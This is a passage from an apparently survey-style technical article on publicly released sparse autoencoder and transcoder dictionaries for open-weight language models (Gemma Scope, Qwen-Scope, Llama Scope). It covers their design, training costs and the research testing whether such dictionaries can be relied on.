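Outside researchers have also examined the dictionaries. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, note that in many models a single direction carries most of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well gets a good score even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. When Delisle and Tan excluded that direction, the fraction of variance unexplained in Gemma Scope 2 was about 2.1 times as high, so its standard scores overstate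 how well it reconstructs the rest of the activations. The effect was much larger in some dictionaries they trained themselves on other models, where the ratio was in the hundreds.

### A longer wait for each new model

Google released Gemma 2 in its 9B and 27B sizes on 27 June 2024, and the first suite of dictionaries came out five weeks later. The 2B model was released on the same day as its dictionaries. Gemma 3 came out on 12 March 2025, except for the 270M model, which followed in August. The Gemma 3 dictionaries came out on 19 December, more than nine months after four of the five models. The second suite is much larger, which may explain some of the delay. Its technical paper is dated 16 September, so the work may have been largely finished three months before the release.

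Google has since released Gemma 4, apparently without a suite of dictionaries. In April 2026 Google's developer documentation listed dictionaries only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and in July Google DeepMind's product page still presented Gemma Scope 2 as the current version. In August *Many Are My Names* described Gemma 3 4B, then well over a year old, as among the most modern models with official autoencoders. Another suite may follow, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

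### Qwen-Scope and other developers

The closest counterpart to Gemma Scope comes from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the company's Qwen Team, describes autoencoders for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The 544 autoencoders cover every layer at two sparsity levels. Five of the models are conventional, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The other two, with 30 and 35 billion, are mixture-of-experts models and use only about 3 billion parameters on each token. Many of the strongest open-weight models now have this design, which Gemma Scope does not cover.

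In other respects Qwen-Scope is narrower. It covers only the residual stream, with no dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs and no transcoders or crosscoders. Researchers can therefore see which concepts are present at each layer but get less help working out how one gives rise to another. Only one of the seven models, the 27B, is chat-tuned. The autoencoders use the TopK rule, with 50 or 100 active latents per token. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page can browse the latents but cannot run new text through them there.

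Google DeepMind presents its suites mainly as a service to safety research, whereas Alibaba Cloud lists controllable output, data classification and synthesis, and model training and optimization among the purposes of Qwen-Scope. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen Team ranked the latents active during the response, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. The team also built this kind of signal into fine-tuning to make unwanted language switches less common. The example is also useful to outsiders because it shows a developer applying dictionaries to faults in its own products, which people who study closed models rarely get to see.

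Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have released a comparable suite for any of its own models. Both companies described large dictionaries in 2024, OpenAI for GPT-4 and Anthropic for Claude 3 Sonnet, but these would be of little use to outside researchers, who cannot access the closed models' activations. Google is so far the only developer of a leading closed model to have published tools on this scale, though for Gemma rather than Gemini.

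## Llama Scope: dictionaries trained by a university group

In October 2024, three months after the first Gemma Scope, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai released a comparable suite for Llama 3.1 8B, a model it had no part in building. Meta had released the model that July. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) describe 256 dictionaries for the base version and hope that researchers will use them as a common language for sharing findings. Several authors also belonged to the Shanghai Innovation Institute or the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, so they may have had more hardware than a typical university department.

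### What the suite covers

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. In each one, He and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream after the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. They also trained transcoders to imitate the MLP, so a quarter of the "256 SAEs" are, strictly speaking, transcoders. Each layer has two dictionaries of each of these four types, one with 32,768 latents (8 times the length of the model's 4,096-number vectors) and one with 131,072 (32 times). The whole suite has about 21 million latents.

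Anthropic and OpenAI had trained much wider dictionaries, but each developer covered only one layer of its model. The Llama Scope paper lists Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million latents at a middle layer, and OpenAI's for GPT-4, with up to 16 million at a late layer. Anthropic's widest dictionary is about 260 times as wide as Llama Scope's widest. A very wide dictionary can pick up rare concepts that a narrow one misses.

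### TopK sparsity and three changes to it

Llama Scope uses TopK autoencoders, which OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier in 2024. Instead of charging a price for each active latent, a TopK autoencoder keeps the *K* highest-scoring latents on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}})\big)$$

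Training then only has to minimise the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the sparsity directly.

The encoder has to learn which latents should fire, since TopK fixes only their number. In the worked example from the opening section, the three latents scored 3, 1 and 2.6 on the activation (3, 1). With *K* = 1, TopK keeps the first and returns (3, 0). With *K* = 2, it keeps the first and third, and the squared error rises from 1 to 3.6 because their directions overlap. Rebuilding the activation exactly takes the first and second latents, so training would have to adjust the encoder until the second outscored the third.

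He and colleagues changed how the autoencoder ranks latents. Training programs commonly reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each step, because otherwise the network can shrink a latent's score and lengthen its direction to compensate. The Fudan team let the lengths vary and ranked latents by score times length, which is the size of their contribution to the reconstruction:

$$\text{keep the } K \text{ latents with the largest } \; \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}})_i \,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

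If one latent scores 2 with a direction of length 1, and another scores 1.5 with a direction of length 2, ranking by score would favour the first. The second contributes more (3 against 2), so the new rule keeps it. The change also removes the need to delete the part of each gradient that would lengthen a direction. Zhengfu He and colleagues conjecture that this deletion adds noise to Adam, the optimiser they used, which relies on running averages of past gradients.

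The team also found that with *K* fixed from the start, some latents did not fire at all until halfway through training. They therefore began with 4,096 active latents and gradually reduced the number to *K* over the first tenth of training, which spread activity more evenly. He and colleagues report that dead latents, which never fire, were rarely a problem, so they left out the extra loss term that other teams use to revive them.

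Dead latents remained a problem for some who train on attention outputs, however. In August 2025 the same team traced them to the fact that attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available space, according to the news list for *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's training software. A latent whose starting direction lies mostly outside that part has little to respond to, so the team starts the latents inside it.

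The Fudan team made its last change after training. TopK activates as many latents for a comma as for a dense technical term, and a latent can stay inactive on a relevant token merely because *K* others scored higher. The team replaced the ranking with a threshold, chosen so that *K* latents fire on average across the training text. Each latent then fires or not regardless of how the others score. The finished dictionary is a JumpReLU autoencoder like those in Gemma Scope, except that it has one threshold for all its latents, while Google's training learns one for each.

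### Public text and one GPU at a time

Meta has not published Llama 3.1's training text, so the team used SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens from web pages, books, code, scientific papers and question-and-answer sites. They kept the sources in their original proportions and cut every document to its first 1,024 tokens, although Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000.

Activations from the same document tend to be similar, so to avoid repetitive training data, the program shuffles activations from many documents in a buffer, which it refills at intervals. It also rescales the activations at each site to an average length of √4,096 = 64. This let the team use a single learning rate for all 256 dictionaries, although the activations differ greatly in size between sites. After training, the team incorporated the rescaling into the dictionaries' weights, so users can feed in the model's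 ordinary activations.

Google had stored its activations on disk, whereas Zhengfu He and colleagues generated theirs during training. Storing activations from all four positions in every layer would have taken about a petabyte per billion tokens. They could train a dictionary on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Each of the wider dictionaries has about 1.07 billion parameters and needs another 17 gigabytes, assuming a generous 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and Adam's averages.

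Llama Scope gives neither the number of training tokens nor the GPU-hours, but a rough cost estimate is possible. The 256 dictionaries have 172 billion parameters. Training them would take about 2,300 GPU-hours per billion tokens, assuming six operations per parameter per token and A100s running at 40% of their peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Running Llama to produce the activations would add about 4,700 hours if each dictionary has its own run, or 600 if the eight dictionaries in a layer share one. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the suite would cost between $4,000 and $11,000 per billion tokens. Even at Gemma Scope's usual 8 billion tokens, the Fudan design would cost less than $90,000, which is a large sum for a university group but within the range of a research grant.

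### Longer texts, chat versions and wider dictionaries

A dictionary trained on the openings of documents may work less well several thousand tokens in, and one trained on a base model may miss what chat training added. Llama Scope tested its dictionaries on longer contexts and on a fine-tuned version of the model. How well a base model's dictionary works on the chat version can depend on the measure used, as it did for Gemma Scope.

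At least one later project on Llama trained new dictionaries instead of relying on transfer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for every MLP in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 131,072 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. Training made four passes through 10 billion tokens of public web text. Under the assumptions above, this would take about 18,000 A100-hours for only 32 dictionaries, so the amount of training text can affect total compute more than the number of dictionaries does.

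He and colleagues also compared latents in the narrower and wider dictionaries. They conclude that a wider dictionary learns new features as well as dividing old ones into finer categories. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, provide some evidence on whether another training run would find the same features. They trained TopK transcoders of increasing width at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, repeated the training from a different random start, and counted the latents in one run that had a close match in the other.

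| Latents in the dictionary | With a close match in the other run | Share of all activations from matched latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

About 30% of the latents in the narrowest dictionary recurred, but only about 2% of those in the widest did. An unmatched latent may still correspond to something real, since a model may represent more concepts than either dictionary can hold. But the result strengthens the case for sharing dictionaries, because laboratories that each train their own will often be unable to compare latents. Laboratories that download Llama Scope can refer to the same latent by number, and anyone can look it up on Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page.

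### Comparing it with the developers' suites

Llama Scope covers more positions per layer than the developers' suites do for models of similar size, but it offers less choice of sparsity.

| Suite and model | Positions covered in every layer | Latents | Sparsity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoder | 32,768 and 131,072 | one |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 and 131,000 | about five |
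| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3 8B | residual stream | about 65,000 | two |

Users who want fewer active latents, perhaps to keep an attribution graph readable, can choose a sparser version of a Gemma Scope dictionary, but they would have to retrain a Llama Scope dictionary.

It is much harder to say which suite reconstructs activations better, because the models and the training text differ. The attention dictionaries also differ, since Google's reconstruct the outputs of the attention heads before the matrix that mixes them, while Fudan's reconstruct the output of the whole attention layer.

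The published scores also use different definitions. Gemma Scope's scores use the average activation as the baseline, while He and colleagues do not subtract the average when computing explained variance. In the opening section's example with an average of (2, 1), that difference alone would raise the explained share from zero to 90%. A higher percentage for Llama Scope would therefore not show that its dictionaries were better.

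Comparisons on a single model are fairer, and those by Rajamanoharan and colleagues slightly favoured JumpReLU over TopK. Shabalin and Piotrowski add some evidence from attribution graphs, using a replacement score that measures how much of the influence in a graph passes through latents instead of unexplained error. Their baseline was an MLP's own most active neurons. With 10 to 100 active latents per token, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than this baseline, but TopK transcoders did not. This result favours Google's dictionaries, but the difference could come from the sparsity rule, the training text, the tuning or the amount of computing.

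### Llama Scope R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It also released smaller models fine-tuned on R1's output, including one based on Llama 3.1 8B. OpenMOSS had dictionaries for the Llama-based model by February, according to Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page.

The team trained the dictionaries in OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* repository on three mixtures of text, which the folder names identify. One is 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, another is 800 million tokens of worked mathematics from OpenR1-Math, and the third has 400 million tokens of each. Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K* page, for a layer-23 dictionary trained on the third mixture, lists 32,768 latents on the residual stream, stored at 32-bit precision. A dictionary of this kind takes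 up 1.07 gigabytes, and the repository holds 103 gigabytes, enough for 96 of them, or one for each combination of layer and mixture.

By the same arithmetic, training all 96 dictionaries would take about 275 A100-hours, plus at most 1,400 to run the model, for a total cost of less than $3,000. With all three sets, a researcher can test whether a latent for, say, checking one's work appears because the model has that concept or only because the dictionary was trained on a lot of mathematics. The training context of 1,024 tokens is a weakness here, because reasoning chains are often many thousands of tokens long.

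The labels also need to be read with care. On Neuronpedia, one latent from the mathematics-only set at layer 15 is labeled "mathematical expressions or calculations involving variables and constants". GPT-4o mini wrote this label, which has no score for how well it predicts when the latent fires. A description that broad could fit thousands of latents when all the text is mathematics.

Researchers have used autoencoders to look for latents that track reasoning, usually by picking those that fire much more on reasoning text than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such candidates in several model families by inserting a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into text without any reasoning. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the model,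 layer and dataset, so a latent that seems to track reflection may simply respond to the word "wait".

### Transcoders from universities and non-profits

Since 2025 much of the community's effort has gone into transcoders. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B in January 2025. These have a skip connection, which Nora Belrose, one of the group's researchers, had proposed and Google later used in Gemma Scope 2. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) acknowledges a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company.

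Community transcoders also exist for several Qwen3 models, but their quality varies. Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluated 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and call those for Qwen3 4B weak. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library that lets researchers train their own cross-layer transcoders, a type Google released only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models. The project's funders include the German research ministry and several philanthropic organisations.

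OpenMOSS has since moved on to attention. Attribution graphs built from transcoders usually hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to that token. In April 2025 the team introduced Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces an attention layer with a large set of simpler units, few of which are active at once. Llama Scope 2, which Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates to April 2026, covers a Qwen model despite its name and combines these units with transcoders for every MLP. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page, a user can select an attention unit and see which pairs of latents made it attend from one position to another. Gemma Scope 2 has no counterpart to this.

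### What a community group can choose, and what it lacks

Google and Alibaba released dictionaries for their own models, whereas OpenMOSS has covered models based on work by Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It could respond within weeks when R1 made reasoning models a popular subject. Smaller projects can fill gaps in a developer's suite. Qwen-Scope, for example, omits the 4-billion-parameter model in the Qwen3.5 series, but *REINS-SAE*, a by-product of a 2026 conference paper on steering, supplies an autoencoder for each of that model's 32 layers. All these groups need a model's weights, so none of them can train dictionaries for Claude or GPT.

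A university group can also pursue questions that a product team has little reason to ask. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, another OpenMOSS project, Ge et al. (2026) trained a crosscoder on snapshots saved during a model's pre-training to follow individual latents over time. Most latents began to form around a particular point, and more complex ones appeared later. This method requires intermediate snapshots, which most developers do not publish even when they release the finished weights.

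Llama Scope used SlimPajama as a substitute for Llama's original training text, which was not available. Its dictionaries may therefore miss concepts that were common in the original text but are rare in SlimPajama. However, anyone can download SlimPajama and repeat or vary the training, which outsiders cannot do with Google's text.

Maintenance depends on the interests of a few people. OpenMOSS still updates its software, which now also runs on Huawei's Ascend processors, but the description file in the Llama Scope R1 repository is only 31 bytes, about the length of a licence line. Even specialists can overlook a poorly publicised release. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses Llama Scope's MLP dictionaries, but its authors knew of no public transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, although He and colleagues had announced 64 a year earlier.

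Model size is the firmest limit, because training one dictionary on one GPU stops working at about 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and a dictionary 32 times as wide as its vectors would need about 30 more during training, so the two don't fit together on an 80-gigabyte card. The OpenMOSS software can split the work across several GPUs, but the cost would still rise, because repeating the whole Llama Scope design on a model of that size would take more than three times as many dictionary parameters as the original, and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama about ten times as many.

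## Tests of whether the released dictionaries can be relied on

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope give researchers access to a model's internals only as far as the latents describe the model. The latents might reflect the text or the training procedure more than anything the model has learned. Even if they do reflect what the model has learned, they might be less useful than the raw activations they came from. Since early 2025 researchers have tested for both problems, and many of the results have been unfavourable.

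### Random models and random dictionaries

Most users navigate a dictionary by its automatic labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether labels that score well show that a model has learned anything. They trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar magnitude, and on the untrained versions that Pythia's makers had published. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no latent could consistently respond to a particular word.

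A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in a set of passages. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. A dictionary's latents can therefore have explanations that score well even when the network has learned nothing.

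One possible reason is that language is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, and a latent that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to label. Heap and colleagues looked for a difference by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

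$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents stayed close to firing on a single token each. The usual score did not measure this effect of training.

In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter relays the view of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers that the result is valid but partly due to the labelling procedure. Some earlier comparisons had also produced different results. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic could tell trained from random one-layer models by their label scores, and Heap and colleagues also found that random versions of their smallest models scored lower than the trained versions.

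Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model intact and randomised part of the dictionary. They trained their own SAEs, with 73,728 latents each, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder and trained the decoder and the thresholds. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

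| SAE (BatchTopK, 160 active latents on average) | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latents, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic labels, and the trained version scored 0.90.

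Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure. The frozen decoder does well at probing and badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and editing.

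The soft-frozen constraint is also looser than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with the concept, so it can still learn a good deal. This is only a partial objection, however, because when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the concept, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and one-latent probing to 0.64.

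They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

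TopK's advantage on synthetic data disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. It therefore gives little reason to prefer Llama Scope, which was trained with TopK, to Gemma Scope, which was trained with JumpReLU. Synthetic results also depend heavily on how the data is generated. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) changed only how they generated the data, and this reversed which of two training methods recovered more features.

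Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They did not test the released suites, and they trained their own dictionaries on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of what most Gemma Scope dictionaries received. Still, their results weaken the case for relying on a released dictionary because of its label scores or one-latent probing accuracy.

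### How much the standard benchmark can tell apart

The probing and editing tests in the table come from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin, one of its creators, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed, which sets a program's random choices. Any spread in the scores was therefore noise. If the scores from five runs have a standard deviation of *s*, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93*s* for the difference to be reliable.

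For one-latent probing, that threshold is 0.035. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029, so a single run could not have separated them reliably, though the experiment averaged three runs. For five-latent probing, the threshold is 0.012, and the trained SAE led the baselines by 0.05 to 0.13. Random dictionaries may therefore appear to do well partly because one-latent probing is too imprecise to detect small differences.

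Chanin found that two of the six tests fail outright. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier deliberately trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. The tester switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. The other, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the latents tied to one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work. When the tester switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as an SAE received more training, when they should have risen.

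The remaining tests can distinguish very different dictionaries but often fail to distinguish similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven were simple measures of reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. Small differences in published scores are therefore a poor reason to choose one suite over another.

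The most reliable test was a newer form of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It was developed from a study of whether dictionaries are useful at all.

### Finding a concept that already has a name

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the released suites Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 9B, and Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the researchers had helped make Gemma Scope. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they recorded the model's activation at the last token, passed it through the SAE, and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They fitted a logistic regression to those latents.

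There was good reason to expect this to help. A classifier should need fewer examples to find a concept if a few latents already correspond to it, even though latents are computed from the activation and cannot contain information that the activation lacks. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested classifiers with as few as two training examples, with classes split as unevenly as 5% to 95%, and with up to half the labels deliberately made wrong.

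Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods, picks whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were uneven. For data with wrong labels, the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations, and the SAE probe did no better.

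SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, for instance when the text was in another language or asked about cartoon characters instead of historical figures. One possible cause is that latents respond to presentation as well as content. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) ran 1,000 requests through 27 pretrained SAEs, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper without changing the request itself. In every SAE, these additions changed the latents more than small edits to wording or punctuation did. The changes were systematic, and latents selected on some variants moved in the same direction on new ones about 95% of the time. A latent that fires on a plain request may therefore fire differently when the same request is inside a long document.

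Some studies have found that SAE classifiers outperform probes on raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, compares one such result, by Gallifant and colleagues, with the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Gallifant and colleagues compared their classifiers only with probes on the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes combining many tokens lost much of their advantage when the baseline also combined raw activations from many tokens. The two studies differ in other ways too, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

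The Google DeepMind team that made Gemma Scope got a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and SAEs did worse than linear probes on the raw activations. This is stronger evidence than most negative results because the team knew the dictionaries well and had good reason to want them to succeed. But harmful intent is a concept people can name and illustrate with labelled examples, and ordinary probes work best on such concepts.

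Some of this work may not require a trained dictionary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary for Gemma 3 4B directly from the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final residual stream into scores for each token. This requires no text, and where it works, researchers with access to the weights avoid the expense of training. On four classification datasets, the dictionary kept between 92% and 100% of a trained SAE's accuracy above chance.

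The usefulness of SAEs for steering is more contested. Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a steering benchmark, in 2025 and reported that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a later comparison of methods for making the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

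### A different seed gives different latents

The tests so far judged one dictionary at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several dictionaries on the same model and the same text, in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They paired up the latents of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same partner.

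Only 30% of latents were shared between training runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. For an SAE with 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% appeared in only one of the nine dictionaries compared. Wider dictionaries overlapped less, in line with the 2% overlap that Shabalin and Piotrowski later found for very wide transcoders. Many of the unshared latents had good labels, so a single dictionary probably leaves out concepts that another run would have found.

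This undermines some researchers' early hope that they could use SAEs to list every feature in a model and then check the list for safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. If each run gives a different list, the absence of a latent for deception is poor evidence that the model has no concept of deception.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. Latents in neighbouring layers may therefore resemble each other partly because they started with the same random values. Researchers who match latents across layers to follow a concept through the model could mistake this resemblance for a property of the model.

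The main reply is that many of the differences matter less than the percentages suggest. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. A latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but most latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable ones fired less often and tended to track surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Switching off unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

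They also found that the unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even when no two of them match. This can happen if, for example, one dictionary uses the four axes of a four-dimensional space and another uses the directions ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). Every direction in the second set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis, well short of 0.7, so none of the latents match, yet both sets span the same space. On this account, the runs find information in the same region but divide that region into different latents.

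A dictionary is therefore more trustworthy as a description of the whole activation than as a list of separate concepts. As a possible remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most, and after brief further training got a dictionary that explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But they used a small model, GPT-2, and narrow dictionaries, and overlap between runs falls as dictionaries grow. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at the size of Llama Scope or Gemma Scope, where it would be more expensive.

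### Finding something nobody had named

Unlike a probe, a dictionary does not need a concept chosen in advance, so it might still find unknown concepts even though it did worse than a probe in tests on 113 known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

In one of their own tests, an SAE probe had to decide whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". It did badly when the team changed the language of the text, so they read the labels of its eight main latents. One responded to mentions of living rooms, but another was labelled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments", which has no obvious connection to the task. When they kept only the latent that OpenAI's o1 model ranked as most relevant, the probe's chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one rose by 0.024 on the changed text. A probe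 on raw activations has a weight for each of 3,584 entries, and those weights would not have shown them this problem directly. Even so, once they had worked out how, they found that simple methods without SAEs could detect misleading patterns and poor-quality data as well as dictionaries could.

In a more important case, Smith and Brinkmann used an SAE to find misaligned features in a preference model, meaning features that affect its scores in ways its makers did not intend. Preference models score answers roughly as human raters would, and developers use them to train chat models. Without a dictionary, someone would have had to guess each fault before testing for it. Kantamneni and colleagues cite this as one of the few cases in which SAEs have helped with a practical task, but note that each case rests on a single detailed example and that the baselines vary in quality.

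Discovery is harder to score than classification because nobody knows how many unexpected concepts there were to find. In the synthetic tests, the dictionaries missed nearly all the rare features, and a hidden fault in a model may well be rare. Researchers can use a dictionary to find signs that something is present, but they cannot rule it out if they find none.

A promising latent still needs testing, and successful steering is weaker evidence than it seems. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. A direction can have two parts, one that tracks a concept but does not affect the output, and another that affects the output but is normally inactive. Changing the activation along that direction then alters the answer through a route the model was not using, so the explanation that the intervention seems to support is wrong.

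By October 2026 the debate had largely moved from whether SAEs work to what they are useful for. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and first trying directions taken from a model's activations when the goal is to control its output. They consider an SAE more compelling when a reusable set of latents helps researchers discover something, compare many questions, or make more specific changes with fewer resources.

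### Why raw activations are still needed

Even researchers who use a dictionary need the activations it was trained on. In the opening section's example, a dictionary used one latent to rebuild the activation (3, 1) as (3, 0). Suppose a researcher doubles that latent to see what it causes. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction gives (6, 0), which also erases the second entry, so any change in the output could come from the erasure. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by adding only the change to the original activation:

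$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f})$$

Here **h** is the original activation, and **f** and **f**′ are the latents before and after the edit. The result is (6, 1), which still includes the part the dictionary failed to capture. This requires read and write access to the model itself.

Most of the tests above depended on open weights too. Heap and colleagues had to randomise a model's parameters, and Kantamneni and colleagues had to compare raw activations with a released dictionary. The tests often needed only modest compute. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single GPU.

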